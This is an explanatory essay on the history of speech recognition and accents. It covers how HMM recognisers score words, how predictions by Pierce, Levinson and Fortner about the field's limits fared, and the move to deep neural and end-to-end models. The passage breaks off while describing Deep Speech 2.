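# Why speech recognition was once judged unlikely to handle accents, and what such predictions teach about forecasting AI's limits

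## How a speech recogniser works and why accents make it harder

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into written text. From the 1960s to about 2010, well-informed people argued that computers would not manage this for ordinary speakers, because their accents, habits and surroundings vary too much. Computers now do a good deal of it, from video captions to dictation, so people who hear that AI will never do something can compare that claim with this earlier doubt.

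An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that marks a speaker's region, social group or first language. A dialect also differs in words and grammar. Most of the doubters wrote about variable speech in general without singling out accents. Accents are still a good example of what worried them, because they cause problems at identifiable points in a speech recogniser.

### Choosing the likeliest words

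From the 1980s to about 2012, most recognisers used the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of speech sounds in sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2007), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a draft chapter of their textbook, explain this design as a way to recover a garbled message. The speaker has a sentence in mind, which the mouth, room and microphone turn into sound, and the recogniser has to work back from the sound to the sentence.

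Write O for the recorded audio and W for a string of words. The recogniser needs the W with the highest probability given the audio, P(W | O). That quantity is hard to estimate directly, so engineers turn it round with Bayes' rule:

P(W | O) = P(O | W) × P(W) / P(O)

The bottom term, P(O), is the probability of the audio itself. It is the same number whichever sentence is under consideration, so it cannot change the ranking and drops out. What remains is the recogniser's whole task:

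best W = the W that maximises P(O | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives P(O | W), the probability of the audio O if the speaker said the words W. The language model, which doesn't use the audio, gives P(W), the probability that someone would say those words.

A speech recogniser first divides the recording into short frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each with about 39 numbers for the energy at different frequencies and how it is changing. The acoustic model then scores how well each frame fits each speech sound of the language. The systems of 2007 calculated these scores using bell-shaped curves that engineers had fitted to many recordings of each sound.

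A pronunciation dictionary connects sounds to words by spelling each word as a string of speech sounds, so "pen" is *p*, then the vowel of "bed", then *n*. The language model was usually an N-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the one or few words before it, using counts from a large body of text. A search program called the decoder combines the dictionary and the language model with the acoustic model. With a vocabulary of 20,000 to 60,000 words, it cannot try every sentence, so it abandons unpromising ones early.

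### Counting the mistakes

Researchers usually score the result by word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript and finds the smallest number of errors that would account for the differences, counting wrong words (substitutions), added words (insertions) and missing words (deletions).

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / number of words actually spoken

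Suppose someone says "please write the address with a pen on the envelope" and the recogniser prints "please write the a dress with a pin on envelope". It has substituted "dress" for "address" and "pin" for "pen", inserted an "a" and deleted the second "the". Four errors over ten spoken words give a word error rate of 40%.

Because inserted words count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%. In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a much rewritten version of the same chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a real 13-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser transcribed "phone upstairs" as "form of stores". The transcript contains ten errors, a rate of 76.9%.

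The measure gives every word the same weight. Missing a "the" counts as much as mishearing "pen" as "pin", though only the second error changes what the sentence means. A good score on a test set is also limited evidence of how well a recogniser works elsewhere. By 2021 recognisers had lower error rates than professional transcribers on two widely used benchmarks, according to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021), yet people still understood speech better than machines did in most settings.

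In a 2007 draft, Jurafsky and Martin put the error rate for English with a strong Japanese or Spanish accent at about three to four times the rate for native speakers on the same task. For comparison, loud car noise multiplied errors by two to four.

### Where an accent does its damage

Vowels differ mainly in their resonant frequencies, and the acoustic model learns a typical range of those frequencies for each vowel from the speakers in the training recordings. If a new speaker's vowel falls outside its usual range, it may be closer to the range for a different vowel, and the frame-by-frame scores will then be highest for the wrong sound.

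Many Americans, particularly in the South, pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike, which linguists call the pin–pen merger. Austen (2021), in *Production and perception of the Pin-Pen merger*, recorded 277 speakers across the United States and found that merged speakers were as likely to use the vowel of "pen" as that of "pin", with no regional or social pattern in which one they used. So an engineer who knew that a caller had the merger still would not know which vowel to correct for.

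The dictionary causes a separate problem. It lists "pen" with the vowel of "bed", so if a speaker says the word with the vowel of "bid", the sounds exactly match the entry for "pin".

Adding a second pronunciation to the dictionary is harmless for a word like "tomato", since no other English word sounds like either version. But a second entry for "pen", to cover speakers who say it like "pin", gives it the same pronunciation as "pin" for every speaker, including those who keep the two apart. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "of", which people often reduce to a single weak vowel. Listing that pronunciation makes "of" easy to confuse with "a". They report that elaborate dictionaries with many variants did not work well, and that most large systems had gone back to very few pronunciations per word.

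In one experiment they describe, researchers told a recogniser which pronunciation the speaker had used for each word, and its error rate on telephone conversations fell from 47% to 27%. A longer dictionary lists the possible pronunciations but doesn't identify the one the speaker used. Shi (2019), in *An Investigation on Prenasal Merger in Southern American English*, had more success with a dictionary altered for the merger, but the task was to align Southern recordings with existing transcripts. This is easier because the words are already known, so an extra pronunciation can't lead the system to choose the wrong word.

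Accents also caused problems for commercial systems. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), Huang, Baker and Reddy, who between them had worked on the field's main systems since the 1970s, recall early trouble when companies took a British English recogniser to Scotland. They write that recognisers of the time relied on a dictionary of native pronunciations. Adding variant pronunciations brought only small gains, and adjusting the acoustic model to accented speech had moderate success.

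An accent is a regular pattern, so the errors it causes are regular too. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (2023) found that second-language speakers of English who shared a first language tended to get the same errors from the recogniser. Because the variation is regular, a system can learn it given enough examples, and the neural recognisers that came later had far more of them.

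### When context rescues a word

The formula also has a second factor, which can outweigh the first. For example, a speaker whose "pen" sounds like "pin" might say "write with a pen". The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Word | Acoustic score | Language model score after "write with a" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| pin | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

The acoustic model scores "pin" three times as high as "pen". But people write with pens, so the language model scores "pen" twenty times as high as "pin". The recogniser multiplies each word's two scores, and the product for "pen" is almost seven times the product for "pin", so it prints the right word even though the acoustic model scored the wrong one higher.

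Suppose the same speaker now says "I found a pen on the floor". People find both pens and pins on floors, so the language model might give "pen" 0.004 and "pin" 0.003. Multiplying these by the probabilities for the sound gives 0.0008 and 0.0018, and the recogniser prints "pin". Context still favours the right word, but not by enough to outweigh the sound, which favours "pin" by three to one. When the right word is an unexpected one, context favours the wrong word too. If the speaker fastened a curtain with a pen and says so, the recogniser will probably print "pin".

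Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested speech recognisers in a setting where context gives almost no help. Sixteen speakers from the Pacific Northwest read single words in the frame "write ___ today", and the researchers ran the recordings through the 2022 Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM systems. The errors included "pen" transcribed as "pin" and "test", spoken without its final *t*, transcribed as "tess". Among the African American speakers, the merger of the "pen" and "pin" vowels coincided with only four of 1,854 errors by Apple's system and four of 2,075 by Google's. These small counts are weak support for the paper's conclusion that vowel differences of this sort drive the gap between ethnic groups.

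Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured on a larger scale how much context helps. They used 34 hours of interviews with African American speakers in Washington, DC, and looked at words in which speakers often drop a final consonant ("test" as "tess") or say *-in* for *-ing*. They transcribed the interviews with wav2vec 2.0, a neural recogniser that works without a separate language model, once alone and once with an N-gram model added. Adding the model cut total errors on these words from 12,734 to 8,283. It cut errors in which the wrong word differed from the right one by one speech sound from 1,006 to 277.

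Those figures probably overstate how much context helps, because Mojarad and Tang built their language model from transcripts that included the interviews they were testing. This made it unusually good at predicting what the speakers would say. The accent features still did harm, with a reduced pronunciation raising the error rate by an estimated two to three percentage points with or without the language model. Confusions between near sound-alikes, such as "pen" heard as "pin", made up less than 10% of the errors.

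People rely on context much more heavily than a recogniser does. They use the topic, the earlier conversation and the speaker's face, while an N-gram model uses only a few preceding words. The engineer John Pierce based his 1969 case against speech recognition largely on that difference.

### Never, not this way, not yet

"Computers can't handle accents" could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

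The prediction about accents could mean that no machine will ever handle them, whatever the method. This is the hardest version to support, because the argument has to cover methods nobody has invented, and a single working system refutes it. A defensible version would have to be narrow. For example, if a speaker has completely merged the vowels in "pen" and "pin", nothing can distinguish the two words by sound alone. That limit is permanent, but it applies equally to human listeners, so it isn't evidence of a limit specific to machines.

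The prediction could instead be a claim about the limit of a method. A good example is the claim that a recogniser with one standard pronunciation per word will confuse some speakers' "pen" and "pin" when the context fits either word. This stays true even after somebody builds a better recogniser on another principle. But such claims can be true and still matter less than they seem to. When engineers proposed Markov models for language, linguists objected that no natural language fits such a simple grammar. According to Huang and colleagues, the linguists were right about language, but the engineers needed only an approximation good enough to rank sentences, and they got one.

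The prediction could also be a claim about timing. Raj Reddy predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. Such systems did arrive, but later than he predicted and at a far lower price. Pessimistic predictions can be just as specific. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* gives "Not by 2030" as its forecast for people wearing augmented-reality glasses and controlling them by voice. Anyone will be able to check that forecast in 2030, whereas "not soon" can't be checked because it gives no year.

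Readers can easily mistake a description of the present for a prediction about the technology's limits. In 2007 Jurafsky and Martin wrote in a chapter on speech recognition that transcribing any speaker in any environment was "still far from solved". The 2026 version of the chapter has nearly the same sentence, although the error rate they give fell from about 20% for telephone conversations to about 6% for telephone conversations between strangers.

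## What sceptics of speech recognition wrote, 1969 to 2010

In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Three years earlier he had chaired the committee whose report ended most US government funding for machine translation, so research funders had reason to notice what he wrote. Sceptics were still making versions of his argument forty years later.

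### Pierce's "unless"

The recognisers of Pierce's time were crude. Furui (2015), in a Japanese retrospective that shares the title of Pierce's letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, describes the machines of the 1950s and 1960s as analogue filters and logic circuits, with rules of thumb for telling sounds apart by their resonant frequencies. Pierce put their accuracy at about 95% with a small vocabulary and a few speakers, and saw no economically sensible use for them.

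Much of the letter is about money and conduct. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a chapter of an online history, reports that Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. He wrote that most people who built recognisers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". According to Furui's summary, Pierce also complained that the spending had produced no basic and certain knowledge.

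His technical argument started from the premise that listeners don't hear every sound or word distinctly, but use their general sense of what a conversation is about to guess what the speaker said. Furui repeats his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English can't. The same sound reaches both listeners, so the native speaker's advantage must come from knowing the language better.

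Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever people say to it, was "simply impossible unless the typewriter has an intelligence and a knowledge of language" to match a native speaker's. That sentence sets a condition and leaves open whether a machine could ever meet it. In the mid-1990s, at least one account of his letter omitted the condition and presented him as claiming a permanent limit, that understanding speech is too difficult for any machine.

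The claim was also only about general transcription, and Pierce left open whether more modest uses of voice control could cover their costs. It was limited in time too, since Furui summarises him as saying that general-purpose recognition looked out of reach for the time being.

KubeDojo lists accents among the things Pierce thought human listeners could handle and recognisers could not, but the passages it quotes from his letter don't mention them. In the noisy train example, the trouble is poor sound, and Pierce compares how well two listeners know English, regardless of who is talking. Although his examples were different, his argument does extend to accents, since a listener who knows what a conversation is about can recover an oddly pronounced word as well as a muffled one.

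Furui writes that the letter led Bell Labs to stop its research on speech recognition, which started again some years later when Itakura, a researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, arrived.

### McCarthy's draft reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, began a reply within weeks. His draft survives in a Stanford computer file dated 29 November 1969. It has blanks for Pierce's job title and the name of his committee, and it is unclear whether McCarthy ever published it.

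McCarthy thought that Pierce was really writing for the people who fund research, and he said so with some heat. On the science he conceded a good deal. He agreed that speakers often leave out phonetic information that is supposed to be there, and that typing what someone said in standard English often requires understanding it. He then gave four reasons why this might matter less than Pierce thought:

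- Nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe using only phonetic and syntactic clues.
- A machine might instead write down the sounds a person actually made. People might be able to read the result, and other programs could process it further.
- When someone talks directly to a computer, the program may know as much as a human listener would about which messages make sense.
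- Research on the meaning of English was advancing, though even more slowly than speech recognition, and engineers could connect the two when it was ready.

McCarthy's point about phonetic and syntactic clues exposes the weakest step in Pierce's argument. Pierce had good evidence that people use their understanding to guess words, but that doesn't show that guessing words requires understanding. An N-gram language model can help a recogniser choose "pen" in "write with a pen" when the speaker's "pen" sounds like "pin", even though the model doesn't understand the conversation. Finding out how well such substitutes for understanding could work required experiments, and in 1969 nobody had the text or the computers to run them.

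The other three points weaken Pierce's argument less. Writing down the raw sounds would leave the reader to sort out the speaker's accent. Having people talk directly to a computer is an easier goal than the general typewriter. To wait for research on meaning is to accept Pierce's view that machines may need to understand it.

McCarthy's own forecast was modest. He reported that Raj Reddy's system could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he called not good enough. He expected that speech might be useful for jobs like giving commands to a shared computer after a few more years of work, with computers ten times as powerful and a screen showing people the words the system had recognised. The two men's views of the near future were closer than the tone of either document suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether the research was worth funding.

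### The accents that ARPA left out

ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, next asked a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University whether a useful speech system was feasible. The group included Reddy and J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider had been too hopeful before, estimating in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM.

The group began with specifications that called for a 10,000-word vocabulary over telephone-quality sound by 1973. It rejected them in its report of May 1971, saying, "Three years is not enough time". According to KubeDojo, the final specifications allowed five years and asked for much less. The system would accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers of General American, the accent of Americans without strong regional features. They would speak into a good microphone in a quiet room,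 using about 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. The system could tune itself slightly to each speaker. The target was a semantic error rate below 10%, with an utterance counted as wrong only if the machine's interpretation would lead it to do the wrong thing.

When Newell's group restricted its specifications to General American, it was choosing a target that it could reach by 1976 and that outsiders could check. The restriction shows that the group saw variety among speakers as a difficulty, because there would be no reason to exclude other accents if they were no harder to recognise. But it doesn't amount to an admission that machines couldn't handle those accents. The same specifications excluded telephone lines, noisy rooms and ordinary grammar, and nobody takes that as a prediction that recognisers would never work over the telephone.

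In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the target, recognising sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words with a semantic error rate of 5%. Three competing systems missed it. The test used three men and two women, who each first read 20 to 30 sentences so that the researchers could tune the system. Harpy took about 80 times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it, at an estimated cost of five dollars a sentence. Harpy succeeded on the agreed terms, but this was almost no evidence about Pierce's general typewriter, and none about speakers with other accents, because the specifications had removed most of what made Pierce doubtful.

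Arthur Samuel, who had written an early program that learned to play checkers, thought the ARPA projects had the wrong goal. Samuel (1973), in *The Case for the Voice Typewriter*, argued that understanding speech is much harder than transcribing it, and that the ARPA systems covered such narrow subjects that they would probably have no commercial use in the foreseeable future. He wrote of the voice typewriter that there was "little doubt but that it can and will be done", and saw the time and the cost as the open questions.

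In Samuel's design, office workers would dictate letters by telephone, and a large computer would process the recordings later. The company would keep data on each regular user to account for differences in how people pronounce the basic sounds. Samuel thought that once the machine had identified those sounds, the remaining steps would depend very little on who was talking. Typists would correct the output, and the system would be worth having if correcting a letter took no more effort than typing it.

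This approach handles accents by learning each customer's speech, so it doesn't help with a stranger on the telephone. But it treats pronunciation as something a machine can learn from examples. A Stanford proposal of July 1973 went further, claiming that machine learning would give recognisers an inherent ability to adapt to different speakers and dialects. Samuel gave no date for his typewriter, so his confident forecast is as hard to score as a pessimist's vague "not soon".

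### Levinson and the wrong kind of progress

By the late 1980s hidden Markov models had made recognisers much better, and the people who built them were writing frankly about what still didn't work. In 1989 five researchers from the main American laboratories, including Makhoul and Jelinek, reviewed the field in *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*. They judged recognisers far inferior to people. They listed variation within and between speakers under "missing science" and said that big improvements might require new theory. They also complained that researchers had too little recorded speech to observe this variation properly, and estimated that the work might need hundreds of hours of speech and billions of words.

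Despite this list, Makhoul and colleagues thought it likely that error rates for large-vocabulary systems would fall by a factor of about five within a decade, and that systems would learn to adjust quickly to new speakers. At the time, systems with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar got 5% to 10% of words wrong in continuous speech.

Stephen Levinson attacked this kind of optimism a few years later at a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, where John Makhoul and a colleague had described recent progress as a "paradigm shift". Introducing a session there, Levinson (1995) argued in *Speech recognition technology* that recognisers were still far from human performance and that closing the gap would take a revolution in thinking.

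Levinson had asked the speakers at the session to compare their best laboratory systems with people. Many of those present replied that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that a machine with human-like performance would work much like the existing ones. Levinson disagreed with both claims and admitted that he was in the minority. Some participants said that machines already matched people on a standard test in which users ask for flight information. Levinson doubted this and added that it would prove little, since researchers had shaped the test around what their systems could do.

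Levinson explained what was missing by comparing speech research to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and described the paths of the planets with circles upon circles. Astronomers could make the system more accurate by adding more circles, and for a time it predicted positions better than the newer theory did. But it did not explain the forces that move the planets. Newton's mechanics did, and astronomers could then calculate the positions from the forces. Levinson thought that speech researchers were, in effect, adding circles by calculating which words someone had said, when they should have been working out what the person meant. He expected that the words would "fall out" once they had the meaning.

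Levinson's argument resembles Pierce's but targets a particular technology. He thought it "highly unlikely that any incremental improvements to our existing technology" would let people talk to machines in ordinary conversation under ordinary conditions. He borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had warned that nobody reaches the moon by climbing a tree, even though the first few metres look like progress.

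Levinson then wrote that technical forecasters tend to be too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the long term. He therefore expected improvements to come "painfully slowly" at first, but human-level recognition to be everywhere within 40 to 50 years of 1995, or between 2035 and 2045. He also allowed that the majority might be right, and that a long run of small improvements might be enough.

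He claimed that the existing methods would fall short and that their replacement would have to put meaning first. The evidence could support one claim without the other. If engineers replaced hidden Markov models with something that still only turned sound into words, and it worked, only his first claim would have been right.

Furui gave a shorter forecast at around the same time. When he had been researching speech recognition for about 20 years, which would be around 1990, someone at NTT asked him how long it would take to reach human level, and he asked for another 20 years. Looking back in 2015, he wrote that many people now used speech recognition but that it was still a long way from human level. He had come to think that Pierce's letter deserved rereading, because recognisers still used so little of the knowledge people draw on when they listen.

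### A sentence about data

Baker, Deng and five colleagues (2009) made the clearest statement that speech varies too much for engineers to cover. In a review of the field, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, they wrote that nobody can "predict and collect separate data for any and all types" of speech. A year later, an essayist quoted this as an admission that the field had failed.

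In the original, those words are the first half of a sentence. The authors continue that, because nobody can collect data for every case, it is important to build systems that can learn from a few examples, or even one, so that they can cope with new kinds of signal, such as accented speech and noise. They add in the next sentence that researchers have already shown the value of adapting systems to new conditions.

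Accents appear here as a reason to fund a line of research. The passage is from a list of six proposed programmes that the article describes as "ambitious but achievable" in three to five years. *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2007), an earlier report by most of the same group, has almost the same sentence in the same place. That report came out of workshops held to find research that lacked funding, which gave the authors a reason both to stress what existing systems couldn't do and to present the remedy as within reach.

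The 2009 article reports that recognisers got much worse when the sound differed from their training data, often even when the difference was slight, and it lists non-native accents and dialects among the causes. It notes that people deal easily with accents they have never heard before. But it also says that performance consistently improved whenever researchers added more relevant data, and that adding data was the simplest way to improve a system on a given task. Its authors wanted new approaches, but nothing in these remarks suggests they thought the existing one was exhausted.

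### Fortner's obituary

The essayist Robert Fortner announced the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition in *Rest in Peas*, published in early May 2010. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". His evidence was a chart of test results for conversational speech from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Accuracy rose through the 1990s and levelled off at about 80%. People reach as much as 98%, so machines were making about ten times as many errors.

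Fortner argued that this was more than a pause. He wrote that adding data and computing power no longer helped and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA (formerly ARPA) had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had stopped testing conversational speech. His explanation was that a recogniser picks the most likely words, but the meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unlikely ones, which the machine tends to replace with more common words that sound similar. He thought more text could not fix this because there were far too many possible sentences. He cited an estimate of 10^570, while Google's collection held only a trillion words.

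He then quoted the first half of the 2009 sentence about data and concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end". He left out the second half, which proposes a way forward, but discussed the proposal later in the essay. He thought the researchers were politely saying that machines would need artificial intelligence before they could recognise speech. People had once expected the reverse, that speech recognition would lead to artificial intelligence.

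The title of Fortner's essay is stronger than its argument. He wrote that nobody needed to settle whether computers have fundamental limits, and he accepted that there was another, harder way forward. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* also read him as describing stagnation. The essay's only flat claim of a permanent limit is a quotation from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who wrote in 1986 that "computers cannot understand language". Their claim is about understanding, and it applies to transcription only if one accepts Pierce's view that a machine can't transcribe speech without understanding it.

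People in the industry answered quickly, including Jeff Foley of Nuance, the company that sold the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a forum post with the same title as Fortner's essay, reproduces much of his reply. Foley objected that an accuracy figure means nothing until someone defines the task. He wrote that accuracy is well above 80% when one person who has trained the software dictates into a good microphone, but agreed that researchers were still working on transcribing conversations between people who take no notice of the machine. He also disputed Fortner's claim that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and credited hidden Markov models with making Dragon possible.

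Foley had a product to defend, and his reply doesn't refute Fortner's main point, since the flat line was for conversation and Foley didn't claim that conversation was solved. Each man was partly right about methods. Baker and colleagues date the use of hidden Markov models in speech recognition to the early 1970s, later than Fortner's dates. They also say that the same approach still dominated more than 30 years afterwards, which supports Fortner's view that the field had long stayed with one idea.

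Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a company that made telephone speech systems, disputed the story about funding. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he wrote that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed funding agencies' priorities, and that DARPA had started a large project to interpret speech and text in several languages. If he was right, the funding shifted for reasons that had little to do with whether English recognition had reached a ceiling.

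A more damaging objection came from a reader of the economics blog EconLog (2010), who pointed out that the curve Fortner had chosen ended in 2002, so it could hardly show what happened afterwards. Another curve from the same source, also for conversational speech, continued to 2004 and was still improving. A pseudonymous commenter on Slashdot, in *Re:Too much too soon, or tackling wrong problem?*, put the word error rate of the best system in DARPA's 2004 evaluation of telephone conversations at 15.2%. A blog comment and a forum post are weak evidence, and test sets differ from year to year, but they suggest that the measurements stopped while the systems were still getting better. Within ten years of the essay, error rates on telephone conversation had fallen far below the level where Fortner saw them stop.

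### Where accents come in

None of these writers said that machines could never handle accents. Newell's group excluded most accents to keep a five-year project manageable. Samuel planned to have the machine learn each user's pronunciation separately, and Baker and colleagues wanted systems that could learn a new accent from a few examples.

The most direct story about an accent in this material comes from a writer in Communications of the ACM, who remembers visiting an industry figure who was showing off the latest speech-to-text software. The host predicted that keyboards would hardly matter within a couple of years, and the software transcribed every word he said. When the writer tried it, it produced gibberish. The host asked where he came from, and he said New Jersey. The host had apparently judged the technology by how well it worked for him.

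### Three arguments

The sceptics' case consists of three arguments, which often appear together. They rest on different evidence, and they fail in different ways.

Pierce, Levinson and Fortner all argue that sound alone doesn't determine the words, so a machine has to know what people mean. The first half is true, since some speakers pronounce "pen" and "pin" the same way. The second half is hard to test, because none of the three says how to measure whether a machine understands. If a machine transcribed ordinary conversation well, one person could say that Pierce was wrong to require a native speaker's intelligence, since the machine had managed without it. Another could say that the machine must have acquired enough of that intelligence to meet his condition. The argument may survive as theory either way, but as a forecast it misled anyone who assumed that Pierce's condition was both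 necessary and very far off.

The argument from unbounded variation starts from the fact that no one can record every speaker, accent, topic and room. Fortner makes the same point about words with the figure of 10^570 sentences. A recogniser therefore has to generalise from recorded speech to new speech, but the argument doesn't show that this is impossible. People also hear a finite amount of speech and still understand strangers. Accents are also regular enough for a system to learn the pattern without a recording of every word. The argument is stronger as a warning about particular speakers, because if systems improve by adding relevant recordings, people whose accents are rarely recorded will get worse results for longer.

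The argument from stalled progress is Fortner's own contribution. It works only if the curve is really flat and there is reason to think that nobody will find a better method. It is doubtful that his curve was flat, and even a flat one would mainly have shown the limits of hidden Markov models trained on the data of the time, not the limits of other methods. Fortner took the plateau as a sign that machines lacked understanding. But a plateau would look the same if researchers had too little data, too little computing power or a sponsor who had lost interest, and he could not tell from the chart which of these was the cause.

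## Experiments that changed how recognisers deal with accents

Before about 2010, engineers who wanted a recogniser to cope with a new accent usually trained another acoustic model, rewrote the pronunciation dictionary or adjusted the existing acoustic model to each speaker. These methods helped somewhat, but engineers had to repeat the work for each new accent. The methods that replaced them learn from many kinds of speaker at once.

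### One accent at a time

The simplest way to handle an accent is to train a separate acoustic model for it. For example, an engineer can train a model only on recordings of Australian speakers and run it alongside the American and British ones. This splits the available recordings into smaller sets, even though speakers of all three varieties pronounce most sounds in similar ways. Kamper, De Wet and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which one model trained on pooled American, Australian and British speech outperformed separate models running in parallel. They also cite 2009 work on northern and southern Dutch, where the best results came from a general model that researchers then adapted with accented speech. Pooling was therefore already useful before neural networks became standard, although some adaptation to accents still helped.

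Engineers could also give each accent its own dictionary. In *Using accent-specific pronunciation modelling for robust speech recognition*, Humphries, Woodland and Pearce (1996) tested a recogniser trained on speakers from London and the South East of England on people from Lancashire and Yorkshire. They transcribed northern speech sound by sound and noted where it differed from the expected pronunciations. They used these differences to build a decision tree, a branching set of rules that predicts how the accent changes a sound in a given context. They then used the tree to generate a new dictionary.

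Two years later, in *The use of accent-specific pronunciation dictionaries in acoustic model training*, Humphries and Woodland (1998) measured how much they could improve an existing recogniser for a new accent when there was too little speech in that accent to build one from scratch. Retraining the acoustic model on that speech cut the word error rate by 20%, and using a pronunciation dictionary specific to the accent cut it by a further 15%.

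Those gains are useful, but they depend on having the dictionary and the recordings. Loots and Niesler (2009), in *Data-driven Phonetic Comparison between South African, British and American English Pronunciations*, call accent-specific dictionaries "prohibitively expensive" for accents with few language resources, such as South African English. Software can guess pronunciations from spelling, but it makes mistakes and needs a large dictionary to learn from. Recordings can be just as hard to get. *Improving the Speech Recognition Performance of Beginners* explains that beginning language learners struggle to read the prompts and often feel inhibited about speaking.

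The third remedy was to adapt a general model to each speaker. One common method applies the same correction to every frame of a person's speech:

adjusted frame = M × original frame + c

Here M is a square table of numbers and c is a list of numbers, both specific to the speaker. If each frame has 39 numbers, the system must estimate 39 × 39 + 39 = 1,560 values, compared with tens of millions in a full acoustic model. A few minutes of speech can be enough to estimate the 1,560 values.

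Having so few values also limits the correction, which can shift a speaker's vowels as a group but can't adjust each sound separately. When researchers used a similar correction for Spanish-accented English, with ten sentences from each speaker, the error rate for individual speech sounds fell by 3.4 percentage points. The sounds that improved least tended to be those that Spanish doesn't have.

Seide, Li and colleagues tested speaker adaptation on telephone conversations in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (2011). An older type of recogniser's word error rate fell from 23.6% to 20.4% when they corrected for the length of each speaker's vocal tract and then adjusted the sound features using a matrix M and an offset c. The recogniser had no correct transcript to adapt to, so it used its own first attempt. This is a weakness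 for people with strong accents, whose first transcripts contain the most errors. In 2014, Huang and colleagues thought that adapting to the speaker and surroundings could halve error rates, but that this was difficult while recognition ran on remote servers.

### Replacing the bell-shaped curves

The next step changed only the acoustic model. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the bell-shaped curves with a deep neural network. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs from the layer below and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers.

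Their network looked at 11 frames at a time, the current one and five on either side, or roughly a tenth of a second of speech. It gave a probability for each of 9,304 classes, which are pieces of speech sounds sorted by the sounds around them. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the audio given the sound, and the network supplies the reverse, so Bayes' rule is needed again:

P(frame | sound) = P(sound | frame) × constant / P(sound)

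The researchers kept the rest of the recogniser and the 309 hours of training speech the same. On a standard set of phone calls, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

The follow-up paper by Seide and colleagues shows where the gain came from. A network with one hidden layer that took a single frame at a time as input had an error rate of 29.4%, which was worse than the curves. Adding the neighbouring frames to the input cut the error rate to 25.7%, and rearranging the same number of weights into seven layers cut it to 19.6%. Smaller refinements produced the rest of the gain. Making the single layer far wider hardly helped, so depth mattered much more than size.

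Researchers had already combined neural networks with hidden Markov models for speech recognition in the 1990s, but they had long assumed that a network couldn't handle thousands of context-dependent classes directly. This prediction from inside the field turned out to be wrong once someone tried it with deeper networks.

The same paper also has a result about differences between speakers. People with shorter vocal tracts have higher resonant frequencies, so older recognisers stretched or squeezed each speaker's frequency scale, trying 20 settings and keeping the best. This reduced errors by 9% with the bell-shaped curves, 7% with a one-layer network and only 2% with the seven-layer network. The deep network had apparently learned to allow for much of the difference. The 2% figure may exaggerate how much it had learned, because 36 of the 40 test speakers also had other recordings in the training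 set. On a test set with no speakers from the training set, the correction reduced the deep network's errors by 5%.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns body size rather than accent. But both change the frequencies of a speaker's vowels, and the network learned to handle differences in body size from a mixture of speakers, without a separate model for each type of speaker.

These results came soon after Fortner declared in May 2010 that accuracy on conversation had stalled at about 80%. The Microsoft group's best older system had an error rate of 18.6%, so Fortner's figure fairly described the older technology. That system used about seven times as much training speech as the new network and adapted to each speaker, but the new network matched it without any adaptation. Seide (2013) reported in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that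 the approach had cut errors on the Switchboard telephone test by more than 40% compared with the older acoustic models. He called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field.

Recognisers overtook professional transcribers on two benchmarks, one of which was Switchboard. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* attributes the decade's progress to large transcribed data sets, faster graphics processors, and better training methods and network designs.

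### From sound to letters

The 2011 recogniser still needed a pronunciation dictionary. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese technology company Baidu built an end-to-end model that turned sound directly into letters. At each time step, their English network gave a probability for every letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". The system then merged repeated letters and removed the blanks, so "pp-e-nn", with hyphens for blanks, became "pen". Training raised the combined probability of all the sequences that reduced to the correct transcript, so nobody had to mark where each sound started and ended.

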